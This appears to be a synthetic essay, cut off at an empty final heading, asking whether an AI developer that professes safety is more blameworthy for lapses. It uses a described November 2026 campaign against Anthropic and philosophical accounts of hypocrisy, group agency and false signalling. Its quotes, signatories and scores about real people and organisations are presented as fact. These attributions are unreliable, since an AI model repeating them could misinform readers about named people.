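# Hypocrisy, broken promises and blame: does professing safety make an AI developer more culpable?

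## The question: the same lapse by a developer that professed safety and one that did not

Some companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say publicly that the technology could do catastrophic harm and that they will handle it with care. When such a company falls short, critics tend to call it a hypocrite, and they usually mean that it is guiltier than a rival that did the same thing without ever claiming to care. They may be right, or the company may only be easier to catch. Philosophers have long studied versions of this problem in work on hypocrisy, promising and blame, psychologists have run experiments on how people judge hypocrites, and courts face a related question in cases about misleading statements.

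The dispute that raises this question most directly began on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Shares in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, started trading the next day. In a short introduction, the organisers grant that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) through recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). They single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. The text that people signed does not mention the rivals. Its signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and object that it uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public.

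By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to the CAIS newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The unusual mix of signatories includes Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award; the Nobel economist Oliver Hart; three Fields medallists; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Several moral philosophers also signed, including R. Jay Wallace, Niko Kolodny, Peter Railton and Jeff McMahan.

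CAIS made three charges in its announcement, which Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, summarised:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its published safety policy, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

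The charge about investors has some independent support. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, reviewed the company's filing for its initial public offering in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). On his reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals without it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) argues that the charges all reflect a "disconnect" between safety branding and conduct.

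Judged on conduct alone, Anthropic is a strange choice of target. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Anthropic came first of nine with a C+ and a score of 2.66, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported, against 0.65 for xAI, 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for Mistral. Yet Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, and Anthony Aguirre, its president, both signed the Statement. They need not be contradicting themselves, since the best of nine developers can still be unsafe. But if it is fair to single Anthropic out, the reason can't be that its record is worse. Part of the reason is timing, because Anthropic was the one selling shares that week, and the rest seems to be what the company says about itself.

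### Safety frameworks and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Much of what a developer says about safety is in its safety framework, a published policy. Typically the developer names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, tests new models for them, and sets the levels at which it will add protections, hold back a release or stop training. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023 and replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* says the RSP sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, described the original pledge in stronger terms, saying Anthropic would stop building its tools if it believed they had advanced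 beyond its ability to control them. Other developers also have frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute grades them as one of its six areas.

### The matched comparison

Suppose two developers release the same model without the same safeguard, such as a filter that stops the model from helping anyone make a dangerous pathogen. Someone uses each model in the same way, and the same number of people die. Both developers knew of the danger and could have afforded the filter. One had said for years that it put safety first, and the other had said nothing about safety. In this matched comparison, the conduct and the harm are the same, and the developers differ only in whether they professed safety.

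"Conduct" here means building, testing and releasing the model. It excludes telling the public that safety comes first, though that is also something a developer does. The distinction matters because professing safety could add blame in two ways. It might make the release itself more blameworthy. Or the two releases might be equally blameworthy, but the developer that professed safety might also be to blame for something separate, such as misleading the people who believed it. For example, if two surgeons botch the same operation while drunk, and one of them had assured the patient that he never drinks, we can think his surgery no worse than the other's and still blame him for the lie.

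Real developers rarely differ only in whether they professed safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, came fairly close to describing such a pair when he compared Anthropic with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) quoted his view that neither company is acting responsibly. OpenAI's staff, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks and are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. But his contrast is between what the two staffs understand, so a reader who blames Anthropic more could be reacting to its knowledge of the danger rather than to its professions of safety. OpenAI is not silent about safety either. It received the top score for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index.

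The charge of hypocrisy invites a comparison between a developer that professes safety and an indifferent one, which raises a similar problem. An indifferent developer neither cares about the danger nor claims to. A developer that professes safety and cares about it therefore differs from the indifferent one in both what it says and what it cares about. Varying these two factors separately gives four cases, all with the same missing filter.

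| Case | What it tells the public | Why the filter is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Professes and cares, but falls short | Safety comes first | It wanted the filter, and talked itself into releasing without it because a rival was about to launch |
| Professes and does not care | Safety comes first | It never meant to build the filter; the safety talk was for customers and investors |
| Says nothing and cares | Nothing | It wanted the filter, and gave way to the same fear of a rival |
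| Says nothing and does not care | Nothing | Nobody there minded whether the filter existed |

A crude bit of algebra shows what goes wrong when both things vary. Let *c* be the extra blame a developer deserves for not caring, and *p* the extra blame, if there is any, for having professed safety. If the two simply add, then:

- a developer that professes and cares carries *p*;
- a developer that professes and does not care carries *p* + *c*;
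- a developer that says nothing and cares carries neither;
- a developer that says nothing and does not care carries *c*.

The difference between the sincere developer that fell short and the indifferent one is *p* − *c*. Someone who finds them about equally bad can conclude that *p* and *c* are similar in size, but not that *p* is zero. Isolating *p* requires comparing two developers that both care, or two that both do not.

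The assumption that the effects add may well be false. Professing safety without caring about it is close to lying, while professing it sincerely and then failing looks more like overconfidence, or perhaps a broken promise. So *p* could be large for developers that do not care and small for developers that do, in which case a result from one pair would not carry over to the other.

Arguments about Anthropic are often about which case it belongs to. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, places it near the developers that profess safety but do not care about it. She says the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and is now dropping it. Part of her evidence is that Anthropic's first safety policy focused on future catastrophes at the expense of harm from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors. That is a fair complaint about priorities but weak evidence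 of indifference, because a company can care a lot about catastrophe and too little about everything else.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the view that the company's concern for safety is sincere. In October 2026 he replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had drawn up nine complaints, from $500 billion in deals for computing power to a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that some of the episodes were mistakes. He answered the rest by listing safety measures for which the company had sacrificed money or goodwill, including its support for a California safety law and its strict biological safeguards. He also appealed to a strategy he calls the "race to the top", in which a developer at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible building is possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in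 *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the measures involved sacrifice, but suspects that other legitimate considerations forced the company to take several of them. Sacrifices are better evidence of caring than words are, so the measures are some evidence that the company is sincere.

Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence for the same conclusion. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its safety stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", but lawyers put nearly every conceivable risk into such filings.

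The Statement's supporters need not agree on whether a developer that professes safety is lying. The signed text refers to courting investors through branding, which suggests calculation. Dan Hendrycks, who heads CAIS, instead described a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which would mean it is not lying.

Nobody in the dispute gives an example of a developer that cares about safety but says nothing about it, and one would be hard to find. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers relied on public data and what the companies told them, so a careful developer that kept quiet would probably have scored badly.

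### Four questions inside the charge of hypocrisy

To call a developer a hypocrite is to make several accusations together, and they need different evidence.

One is that the developer acted wrongly. Wrongness belongs to the act, and a release is wrong if the developer ought not to have made it, given the danger to other people. The two releases in the matched comparison look alike in this way, unless the professing developer had in effect promised to include the filter, in which case it also broke a promise. One can hold views about responsibility while leaving the question of wrongness open, as Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory, does under his pen name in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He has no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to build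 it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that whoever does so acquires a greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it. His argument depends on what a developer undertakes to build, so it would also apply to one that had never advertised its caution.

Culpability, or blameworthiness, is how much blame an agent deserves for what it did, as distinct from how bad the act or its results were. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has done something terrible but may deserve no blame. Culpability depends on what the agent knew, what else it could have done, and its quality of will, meaning the concern or lack of concern for others that the action expresses. Excuses also affect culpability. The usual excuse in AI is competition, and Anthropic's accusers recognise its force. The Center for AI Safety's *AI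 Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up development, which then gives developers a reason to loosen them further. Any excuse this pressure provides applies to both developers in the matched comparison, so it cannot by itself explain a difference in their culpability.

Standing to blame is a critic's entitlement to address blame to someone. A critic can lack it even when the blame is accurate, as when a man who is always late scolds a colleague for lateness. If Anthropic's defenders pointed out that Igor Babuschkin, one of the signatories, co-founded xAI, which received one of the failing grades, they would be questioning whether he is well placed to complain. (He now runs a different company.) His standing does not affect whether the complaint is true.

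The last factor is how easily someone can prove that the developer did wrong. Professing safety can make a wrong easier to prove without making it worse. Two of the three charges against Anthropic depend on its earlier public statements. A developer that never warned about recursive self-improvement cannot contradict its own warning by pursuing it, and a developer that never published a commitment to pause has none to drop. Critics could bring the third charge, about lobbying, against a silent rival unchanged. For the missing filter, they could hold the professing developer to its own published standard, but with the silent one they would first have to establish what a careful developer ought to have done.

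Proof and culpability are not entirely separate. A published policy can make a lapse easier to prove. It is also evidence that the developer knew about the danger, and that knowledge can be a reason to think the developer more culpable.

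## What hypocrisy is, and whether a company can be guilty of it

Hypocrisy requires more than a mismatch between a developer's words and its conduct, because people sometimes fail to do what they recommend for innocent reasons. Bartel (2019), in *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia*, imagines someone who condemns alcohol and then orders wine by mistake from a menu in a language he can't read. Philosophers disagree about what else hypocrisy requires, so the same developer can be a hypocrite on one definition and not on another.

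The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes two traditions of thought about hypocrisy. In one, hypocrites advocate principles they do not hold, to mislead people. In the other, they apply standards to others that they do not apply to themselves. Crisp and Cowton (1994), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Seriousness*, thought that earlier discussion had failed because it missed how many forms hypocrisy takes. In their view, all the forms involve a failure to take morality seriously.

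That proposal has not held up well against counterexamples. An egoist who openly cares nothing for morality fails to take it seriously but is not a hypocrite. Conversely, in *Pure Hypocrisy*, Lynch and Fisher (2012) describe a hypocrite who is sincere and morally serious "all the way down", such as a crusader who breaks moral rules while defending them. Dan Hendrycks describes Anthropic as a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good, which is close to this kind of hypocrisy.

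### The rival definitions

On the pretence account, a hypocrite pretends to be better than he is so that people will think well of him. The best example is Molière's Tartuffe, who feigns piety to raise his standing and seduce his benefactor's wife. The word "hypocrisy" comes from the Greek for acting a part. But some hypocrites aren't pretending. In *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, Isserow and Klein (2017) take up the philosopher Daniel Statman's point that a person can suddenly realise he has been a hypocrite all his life, which would make no sense if hypocrisy had to be deliberate.

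Some defenders of the account reply that such a person is deceiving himself. Rossi (2021), in *Hypocrisy Is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, answers with the example of the biblical King David. David took another man's wife and caused the man's death, and was later furious at a story about a rich man who killed a poor man's only lamb. He may have been too complacent to think about what he had done. In that case he held no false belief about it, and so was not deceiving himself.

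Bartel argues that some hypocrites deceive others about what they believe, while the rest believe what they say but lack the will to act on it. On this view, the wrong in hypocrisy is just the wrong of deceit or of weakness. If Bartel is right, critics of a developer that professes safety should stop calling it hypocritical and say whether they think it is deceitful or weak-willed.

Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, like others before them, see hypocrisy as making an exception of oneself. They develop their definition in three steps, starting with an example in which two students, Jeff and Kate, both cheat on a law school admission test and Jeff then criticizes Kate for cheating.

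- The simplest definition makes Jeff a hypocrite because he blames Kate for something he is also to blame for. But Jeff might be full of remorse and blame himself just as much, and then the charge loses its force.
- A better definition adds that Jeff does not blame himself. This goes wrong for Laura, who was once rude to a colleague and let herself off. She has forgotten the episode and become more considerate, and would blame herself if she remembered it.
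- The final definition therefore looks at dispositions. A hypocrite has culpably broken a norm and is disposed to blame others, but not herself, for breaking it, with nothing to justify the difference.

Fritz and Miller object to this disposition because it is unfair, and they argue that it deprives hypocrites of the standing to blame. R. Jay Wallace, one of the philosophers who signed the statement against Anthropic, similarly holds that hypocrites give their own interest in escaping blame more weight than other people's.

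Their definition works least well for hypocrites who blame no one, or who blame themselves. Rossi (2018), in *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy*, points out that Tartuffe only pretends to blame people for their religious failings, since he doesn't care about religion. A lecherous priest might counsel his parishioners against premarital sex with nothing but compassion. And Ted Haggard, an American preacher who campaigned against gay marriage while seeing a male escort, may have blamed himself bitterly the whole time. This matters for AI because much of what a developer says when it professes safety is about itself. A developer that advertised its own caution and felt no inclination to criticise rivals could not be a hypocrite in Fritz and Miller's sense, however far it fell short.

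Rossi's own definition in 2018 had three conditions. Someone is a hypocrite about a norm or ideal if he

- is responsible for failing to live up to it,
- is disposed to communicate commitment to it, and
- is not disposed, and has no good reason not to be, to accept other people's blame for the failure.

"Accept" here means submit to, so Haggard counts as a hypocrite even if he privately agreed with everything his critics would have said. The "good reason" clause exempts people like Hans, an official in Nazi Germany who professes Nazi ideals to others but secretly grants visas to Jews. The definition works for Tartuffe, the priest and Haggard, but it has trouble with Ann, a thief in Shea's *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*. Ann resents people who steal, always concludes that her own thefts were justified, and doesn't bother to hide them. When people blame her, she puts up with it graciously because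 she thinks they lack her moral insight. She submits to blame in Rossi's sense, yet she still looks like a hypocrite.

The 2021 definition replaces the condition about accepting blame with one about character. A hypocrite's actions or attitudes are inconsistent, they express values that she holds or claims to hold, and the inconsistency reflects badly on her by showing pretentiousness, self-righteousness, complacency or partiality, or at least an attitude typical of one of these. King David counts because he was complacent, and Ann counts too. The definition is harder to apply to an example from Isserow and Klein, in which a father lectures his children against smoking while hiding his own smoking from them. His children would call him a hypocrite if they found the cigarettes. But he acts out of concern for them, and Rossi defines pretentiousness as misrepresenting oneself to gain some advantage.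 Rossi could deny that the father is a hypocrite, but that would mean disagreeing with the children and probably with most other people.

Isserow and Klein write that hypocrites have, "by mismatch between judgments and actions, undermined their claim to moral authority". A moral authority is someone whose guidance others follow and whose praise and blame carry extra weight. People usually acquire this status by talking, since nobody can watch everyone's conduct, and Isserow and Klein compare the arrangement to buying now and paying later. The hypocrite accepts the esteem but doesn't act in the way that would justify it. This explains why people call a vegan a hypocrite if she praises the environmental benefits of her diet but never takes the bus, even though she has said nothing about buses. She has claimed authority on the environment in general. A developer that asks governments and customers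 to treat it as the responsible one makes a similarly broad claim, so critics can fairly hold against it conduct that its safety framework doesn't mention.

The hardest case for this view is a version of Haggard that Rossi invented for another purpose. This Haggard sincerely condemns homosexual sex, lapses once, feels terrible, tells his congregation, resigns and stops preaching on the subject. The mismatch between his judgments and his actions has undermined his claim to authority, and he resigns because he agrees that it has. Yet he doesn't seem to be a hypocrite, only someone who failed and admitted it. Isserow and Klein say that distinguishing hypocrisy from weakness of will is outside their project, which leaves their definition too broad here.

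Shea takes the narrowest view of the five. She argues that the vice of hypocrisy is sparing oneself the pain of blame that one believes is deserved while blaming others for the same thing. A person can do this inwardly, by never admitting to herself that her conduct is of the blameworthy kind, or outwardly, by knowing that it is and hiding it. Shea illustrates the difference with a friend who is always late, denies it when challenged, and resents you when you start coming late too. You assume she thinks the rules don't apply to her. Then you find her diary and learn that she is deeply ashamed of her lateness. She is still a hypocrite, but you now fault her for cowardice rather than self-importance.

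Shea's account leaves out plain liars. Her example is a gay politician in a homophobic society who hides his sexuality and attacks an openly gay rival to win votes, without believing that homosexuality is wrong. He isn't dodging blame that he thinks he deserves, so he falls outside her account. Shea grants that he is a hypocrite in the everyday sense, but says his offence is lying and exposing someone to a punishment he believes unjust. By the same reasoning, Tartuffe would not have the vice of hypocrisy, which is hard to accept. The distinction is still useful, because a developer that lies about safety wrongs people by lying, and we have to set that wrong aside to see what hypocrisy adds.

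### Weakness, a change of mind, inability and aspiration

Companies accused of hypocrisy usually reply that they meant what they said but slipped, that they have since learned better, that what they promised proved impossible, or that it was only ever a goal. Any of these can be true.

Ordinary people do not treat weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgment, as a defence. *The Character of the Hypocrite* (Bloomfield, 2018) reports survey experiments by Mark Alicke and colleagues in which 83.2 per cent of participants judged a priest hypocritical for a single affair that he gave in to out of weakness, and 91.8 per cent did so for repeated affairs. Philosophers are more lenient, and most of them look at what the person does next. Rossi contrasts two versions of Haggard. One confesses and resigns. The other feels guilty after each lapse, avoids dwelling on it because he wants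 to go on seeing himself as pious, and stays indignant at others who give in to the same temptation. The second blames himself but is still a hypocrite, because he demands that others take responsibility and does not do so himself. Whether a developer that gave way under pressure told anyone therefore matters more than how it felt about the release.

An honest change of mind also produces a mismatch between what someone used to say and what she does now. Rossi gives the example of Polly, a new geology graduate who tells a friend that working for an oil company would be deeply immoral. The friend mentions that the starting salary is $500,000. Some weeks later Polly has taken a job with BP and explains that the science is less clear than she had thought. The salary may only have prompted her to read more, in which case it would be a mistake to dismiss her new opinion because of its origin.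 Or she may have wanted the job, read selectively, and come to believe that she weighed the evidence fairly. In that case she is a hypocrite because her account of her reasons is false, even though she believes it.

The same test applies when a developer loosens its safety framework just as the safeguards become expensive. The timing is a reason to look closely, but it doesn't prove hypocrisy. The charge is weaker if the developer says openly that it has lowered its standard. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, describe a less honest practice they call re-narration, in which a company selectively edits its past to support what it does now. A developer would be doing this if it claimed that its old policy had always meant what the new one says.

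Inability is a better excuse than weakness, but it has limits. Suppose a developer says it will test whether its models deceive their users, works hard at it, and finds that nobody knows how to build a reliable test. It isn't a hypocrite for lacking the test. But inability doesn't excuse releasing the model anyway, because the developer could have held it back. It also doesn't excuse a developer that knew from the start that the test was out of reach. Honest ignorance is a similar excuse. Rossi's Foolish Fritz condemns gambling and then sends $25,000 to an email swindler, sincerely believing that a loan to a prince involves no risk. Fritz is at fault for being gullible, but he isn't a hypocrite.

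A company can truthfully say "We aim to put a filter on every model" before any model has one, but it can't yet say "Our models carry filters." Christensen and colleagues observe that companies often describe their ambitions as if they were existing practice, because bold wording helps their reputation and motivates their staff. They see some good in this, since it gives critics something to hold the company to. They cite research on Shell in which talk of sustainability drew the company into dialogue with its critics and eventually changed some of what it did. They also admit that the improvement may never arrive. Large chocolate makers have all expressed support for ending child slavery, but cheap cocoa from West Africa still depends on child labour.

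Isserow and Klein's idea of a "disowning preface" suggests how a developer can state an aspiration without hypocrisy. Someone who begins "I'm not in a position to criticize him, but" claims less authority before making the criticism. A developer does the same if it writes that it does not yet meet the standard it describes. The statement is an aspiration if readers can tell from it what the developer does today. Calling it an aspiration afterwards is no defence if it would lead readers to believe that the safeguard already exists.

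### Five developers

The definitions give different results when applied to the same cases. Suppose there are five developers, each treated for now as if it had a single mind. All five have said that no model should be released unless it has passed tests for help with dangerous pathogens and has a filter to block such help. All five have also criticised rivals that skipped either step.

- One lies about its tests. It never ran them, thinks they are a waste of time, and publishes made-up results.
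- One deceives itself. Its model failed, it badly wanted to release, and it talked itself into believing that the test was faulty. It announces in good faith that the model met the standard.
- One gives way to a launch deadline. It believes the filter is necessary, releases without it because a rival is launching the same week, feels bad, and leaves the old statement on its website.
- One announces that it is lowering its standard. It says that it will no longer insist on the filter, gives its real reason, keeps to the new standard, and stops criticising rivals for failing the old one.
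- One demands rules for rivals that it does not keep. It urges governments to make filters compulsory, openly ships without one, and dismisses complaints on the ground that its own staff are unusually careful, which is no substitute for a filter.

| Developer | Pretence | Exception-making | Failed commitment | Vicious inconsistency | Lost authority | Dodging deserved blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
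| Lies about its tests | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deceives itself | Only if fooling oneself counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives way to a deadline and hides it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Announces a lower standard | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Demands rules it does not keep | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under two of the definitions, the lying developer isn't a hypocrite because it doesn't believe in the tests. It is only pretending to blame its rivals, and it isn't avoiding blame it thinks it deserves. The developer that gave way to the deadline blames itself, so it isn't a hypocrite under Fritz and Miller's definition, but it is under the others. If it had told the public about the missing filter on the day of the release and accepted the criticism, its case would resemble that of the Haggard who resigned, and it would be a hypocrite only under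 the definition based on lost authority.

The developer that demands rules for rivals is probably the one most people would call a hypocrite first, though it isn't pretending. Bartel might even clear it of hypocrisy, since he holds that a person who sincerely but falsely believes himself exempt from a rule is simply mistaken. That seems too generous, because people easily come to believe sincerely in exemptions that suit them, and a developer with a policy team can check. Bloomfield treats this kind of hypocrisy as negligence, since we blame people for failing to know themselves when a little reflection would have been enough. The survey participants largely agreed. Ninety per cent said that a student who criticised slackers was hypocritical if he knew he was one, and 74.3 per cent said so even if he honestly believed he was studying as hard as he could.

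Announcing a lower standard is not hypocrisy under any of the definitions, provided that the stated reason is the real one. But it may still be seriously wrong. A developer could honestly announce that it was removing all its safeguards, and people could die as a result. And the lying developer is surely no less guilty because two definitions of hypocrisy don't fit it. So whether a developer is a hypocrite is a poor measure of how much blame it deserves. Rossi separates the two questions, arguing that hypocrisy always reflects badly on a person's character or judgment, but that whether sanctions are fair also depends on whether the person could have avoided the hypocrisy.

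Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 looks like an announced lowering of a standard, since the company published the new version. To show that the change was hypocritical, critics would have to show that the company's stated reasons were not its real ones, or that it kept claiming the credit it had earned with the old commitments. The signed statement's objection to safety branding is an argument of the second kind.

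### When one department speaks and another acts

No real developer is quite like any of these, because companies do not have a single mind. The people who write a safety framework seldom decide when a product launches. If the policy staff believe what they wrote and the product staff never said it, it isn't obvious that anyone is a hypocrite.

Isserow and Klein think it is less difficult than it seems to apply the charge of hypocrisy to a group. When China accuses the United States of hypocrisy over human rights, people understand the accusation without first deciding whether a country can have beliefs or feel resentment. On their view, the charge mainly means that nobody should take the country's high-handed pronouncements seriously, and that can also be true of a company with no inner life. Definitions that rely on blaming attitudes or on the pain of deserved blame are much harder to apply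 to companies. A company may try to avoid fines and bad press, but it doesn't feel the pain of being blamed.

Isserow and Klein's answer explains why outsiders can discount what a company says, but it doesn't show that the company deserves blame. To deserve blame, the company has to be an agent of some kind. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be an agent, forming judgments and goals and acting on them, and that its judgments are not simply those of its members added up. For example, suppose a release board has three members, and company policy is to release a model if and only if the tests were thorough and the filter works.

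| Board member | Were the tests thorough? | Does the filter work? | Should the company release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member reasons correctly, yet a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects what follows from the two together. The board can't act on all three majorities. If it votes on the conditions and applies the policy, it will release the model and report that both conditions were met, though two of its three members each think that one was not. Most of the board rejects that position, but it is still the company's, because the company's procedure produced it and the company acts on it.

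List and Pettit set three conditions for holding such a group responsible: it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. A developer deciding whether to release a model meets all three. It can also profess one judgment and act on another, which is enough for hypocrisy under the definitions based on commitment and authority.

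Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, gives reasons to doubt that companies even try to be so coherent. In *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986), he argues that organisations need support from outside groups with incompatible demands, so they reproduce the conflict internally. They set up subunits that work against each other, and their talk, decisions and products do not match. He calls such output hypocritical and regards it as useful to the organisation. In later work, as Christensen and colleagues summarise it, he made the stronger claim that talk and decisions in one direction compensate for action in the other. For example, a company that sets up a gender equality council reassures everyone that it is dealing with the issue, and can then put off doing anything about it.

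This analysis plausibly applies to an AI developer. Governments and worried citizens want caution, investors want growth, and many of the researchers it hopes to hire want both. One complaint about Anthropic is that it warns the public about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as an advantage. Brunsson would expect a company under these pressures to do this. It doesn't prove hypocrisy, because a technology can be both dangerous and lucrative, and a company can honestly say so to both audiences. Suspicion should grow if the company tells each audience only the part it wants to hear.

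Christensen and colleagues think that Brunsson overlooks how the effect of talk can change over time. Talk may replace action one year and force the company to act the next, once critics begin to quote its words back at it. If so, a safety team founded mostly for show could later gain enough influence to stop a release. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between companies.

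Brunsson's account conflicts with List and Pettit's less than it seems to, because he describes how organisations commonly behave and they describe what organisations are capable of. A company that can notice contradictions between its departments, and has the power to address them, is responsible if it lets them stand. The fact that such behaviour is common explains it and may make it less shocking, but is not much of an excuse. If anything, Brunsson's account makes a company more culpable if its executives understand the arrangement. They would be keeping a sincere safety team partly because its sincerity makes it easier for the product team to get away with its conduct.

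When one department speaks and another acts differently, the company is plausibly a hypocrite if the speakers had authority to speak for it, the actors had authority to act for it, and someone in charge of both could see that the words and actions conflicted. If the speakers or actors lacked that authority, they were only employees overstepping their roles. If nobody in charge of both could see the conflict, there may be no hypocrisy, though the company can still mislead people.

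### Sincere employees and a misleading company

Suppose that in March a developer's communications team wants to publish the sentence "We test every model for biological risk before release." The writer asks the head of testing whether it is true, and she correctly says yes, because every new model is tested. In June the product team takes one of the tested models, trains it further on biology papers for drug companies, and sells it under a new name. The product lead, who has read the sentence, checks that the original model was tested and concludes in good faith that the new product is covered. The testing team never hears about it, because the company's systems record the product as a version of an old model. The sentence stays on the website, and a drug company reads it and buys access. But nobody has tested the new version, and the extra training has made it far better at explaining how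 to make a pathogen more dangerous.

Nobody lied, gave in to temptation or claimed an exemption. But the sentence is false as any customer would read it, and the company has misled the drug company about something that could kill people.

On most of the definitions, the company is not yet a hypocrite, because it is not pretending or dodging blame. Isserow and Klein say that someone can lose authority through serious factual errors without being a hypocrite, and this case is closer to an error than to a betrayal. Rossi's 2021 definition could still make the company a hypocrite if it was so pleased with its reputation for testing that nobody thought to ask whether the sentence was still true, because that would be complacency.

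Culpability does not depend on that label. The writer asked the right person and deserves little blame. The head of testing answered the question truthfully, though she might have asked whether "every model" included later versions. The product lead deserves somewhat more blame if people in his job know that further training can change what a model can do, because he would then have had a reason to ask for new tests.

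Most of the blame belongs to the executives, who let the company make a public promise about all its models but gave nobody the job of making sure the company kept it as the products changed. That is ordinary negligence, and their sincerity doesn't excuse it, just as sincerity wouldn't excuse a hospital manager who never arranged for anyone to check the oxygen supply.

Suppose instead that the executives did nearly everything right. The reviewer they appointed followed a sensible procedure, and the gap arose because the word "model" meant different things in two databases. Each person's share of the blame is then close to nothing, although the company still had all the information it needed and the power to put it together. List and Pettit would hold the company responsible for the harm that individual blame doesn't cover. Otherwise, they point out, people could arrange their work so that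 serious harm was never anyone's fault. Somebody still owes the drug company an explanation and a remedy, and when no individual is at fault, only the company is in a position to provide them. One might object that a company cannot feel guilt and that any penalty really falls on shareholders and staff. That is a good reason to take care over penalties, but it doesn't remove the duty to explain and remedy the harm.

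Suppose that in August an outside researcher emails the company to say that the new product was never tested. The head of product and two executives read the email. A large contract is due to be signed in September, so they decide to run the tests in October and leave the sentence in place until then. The writer and the head of testing do not know about this and remain blameless. The three who read the email are now knowingly letting customers believe something false about a danger to life. The company is now a hypocrite too, because people with authority over both its statements and its products have seen that the two do not match and have chosen to keep benefiting from both.

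## Professed safety as a false signal: the argument and the experiments

The drug company in the last example paid for a model because of a false sentence about testing, and from August the developer's executives knew it. An indifferent developer that sold the same untested model and never mentioned tests would have put the same people in danger, but it would not have tricked its customer. This is the simplest reason to think that professing safety makes a developer guiltier. The argument has four premises:

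1. Professing safety wins a developer trust, staff, investment and lighter scrutiny.
2. People provided these because they believed the developer was careful, and that belief was false.
3. The developer caused the belief, and it is wrong to get things from people by causing them to believe something false.
4. An indifferent developer that says nothing about safety has not done this.

If all four are true, the developer that professed safety has committed one more wrong than an indifferent developer that acted the same way and caused the same harm.

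The deception usually wrongs different people from those the release harms. A person who dies because the filter was missing may never have heard of the developer, and the investors and employees it deceived may suffer no harm. So the dead person's family has much the same complaint whether or not the developer professed safety.

The case is different if the deception helped cause the deaths. Suppose a regulator skips inspections of both developers that would have caught the missing filter and saved lives. It skips the professing developer because it trusts that developer's assurances, and the silent one because it is short of inspectors. Only the professing developer escaped inspection because of its deception, so it seems fair to blame it more for the deaths themselves, as well as for misleading the regulator.

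### What professing safety wins

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies testing the idea that hypocrites send a false signal, meaning a statement or gesture that leads others to credit them with a virtue they lack. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the first study, in which 619 people read four short stories about possible wrongdoing, such as a student cheating on a take-home chemistry exam. In some versions the character they would later rate condemned the offence, and in others somebody else did. Participants thought better of the character who condemned it, but only when they had no information about how that character behaved.

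Outsiders are often in that position with AI developers, because they can't see most of the testing and so go by what the developer says. In the second study, condemning an offence improved a character's reputation more than stating outright that he or she did not commit it. If companies are similar, a developer may gain more from warning about reckless competitors than from describing its own precautions. But the participants were judging strangers in short stories, whereas an investor in an AI company has lawyers and a prospectus to rely on.

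The evidence is mixed on whether professing safety reduces scrutiny. Lönnqvist, Rilke and Walkowitz (2015), in *On Why Hypocrisy Thrives*, argue that moral posturing can create reasonable doubt and so deter punishment, but Anthropic told investors that its safety stance might bring it more scrutiny. Both effects could be real, since officials who share a developer's worries may trust it, while those who dislike its message may look for reasons to act against it.

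Investment is a doubtful case, because most investors want a return. A fund that bought Anthropic's shares because it expected the company to win the race would presumably have bought shares in a less scrupulous company with the same prospects. The premise is most plausible for staff. A researcher might turn down a better-paid job because she believes that this developer will hold back a dangerous model. If the developer never meant to do so, it has taken years of her work under false pretences.

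### Whether the belief was false, and whose fault that was

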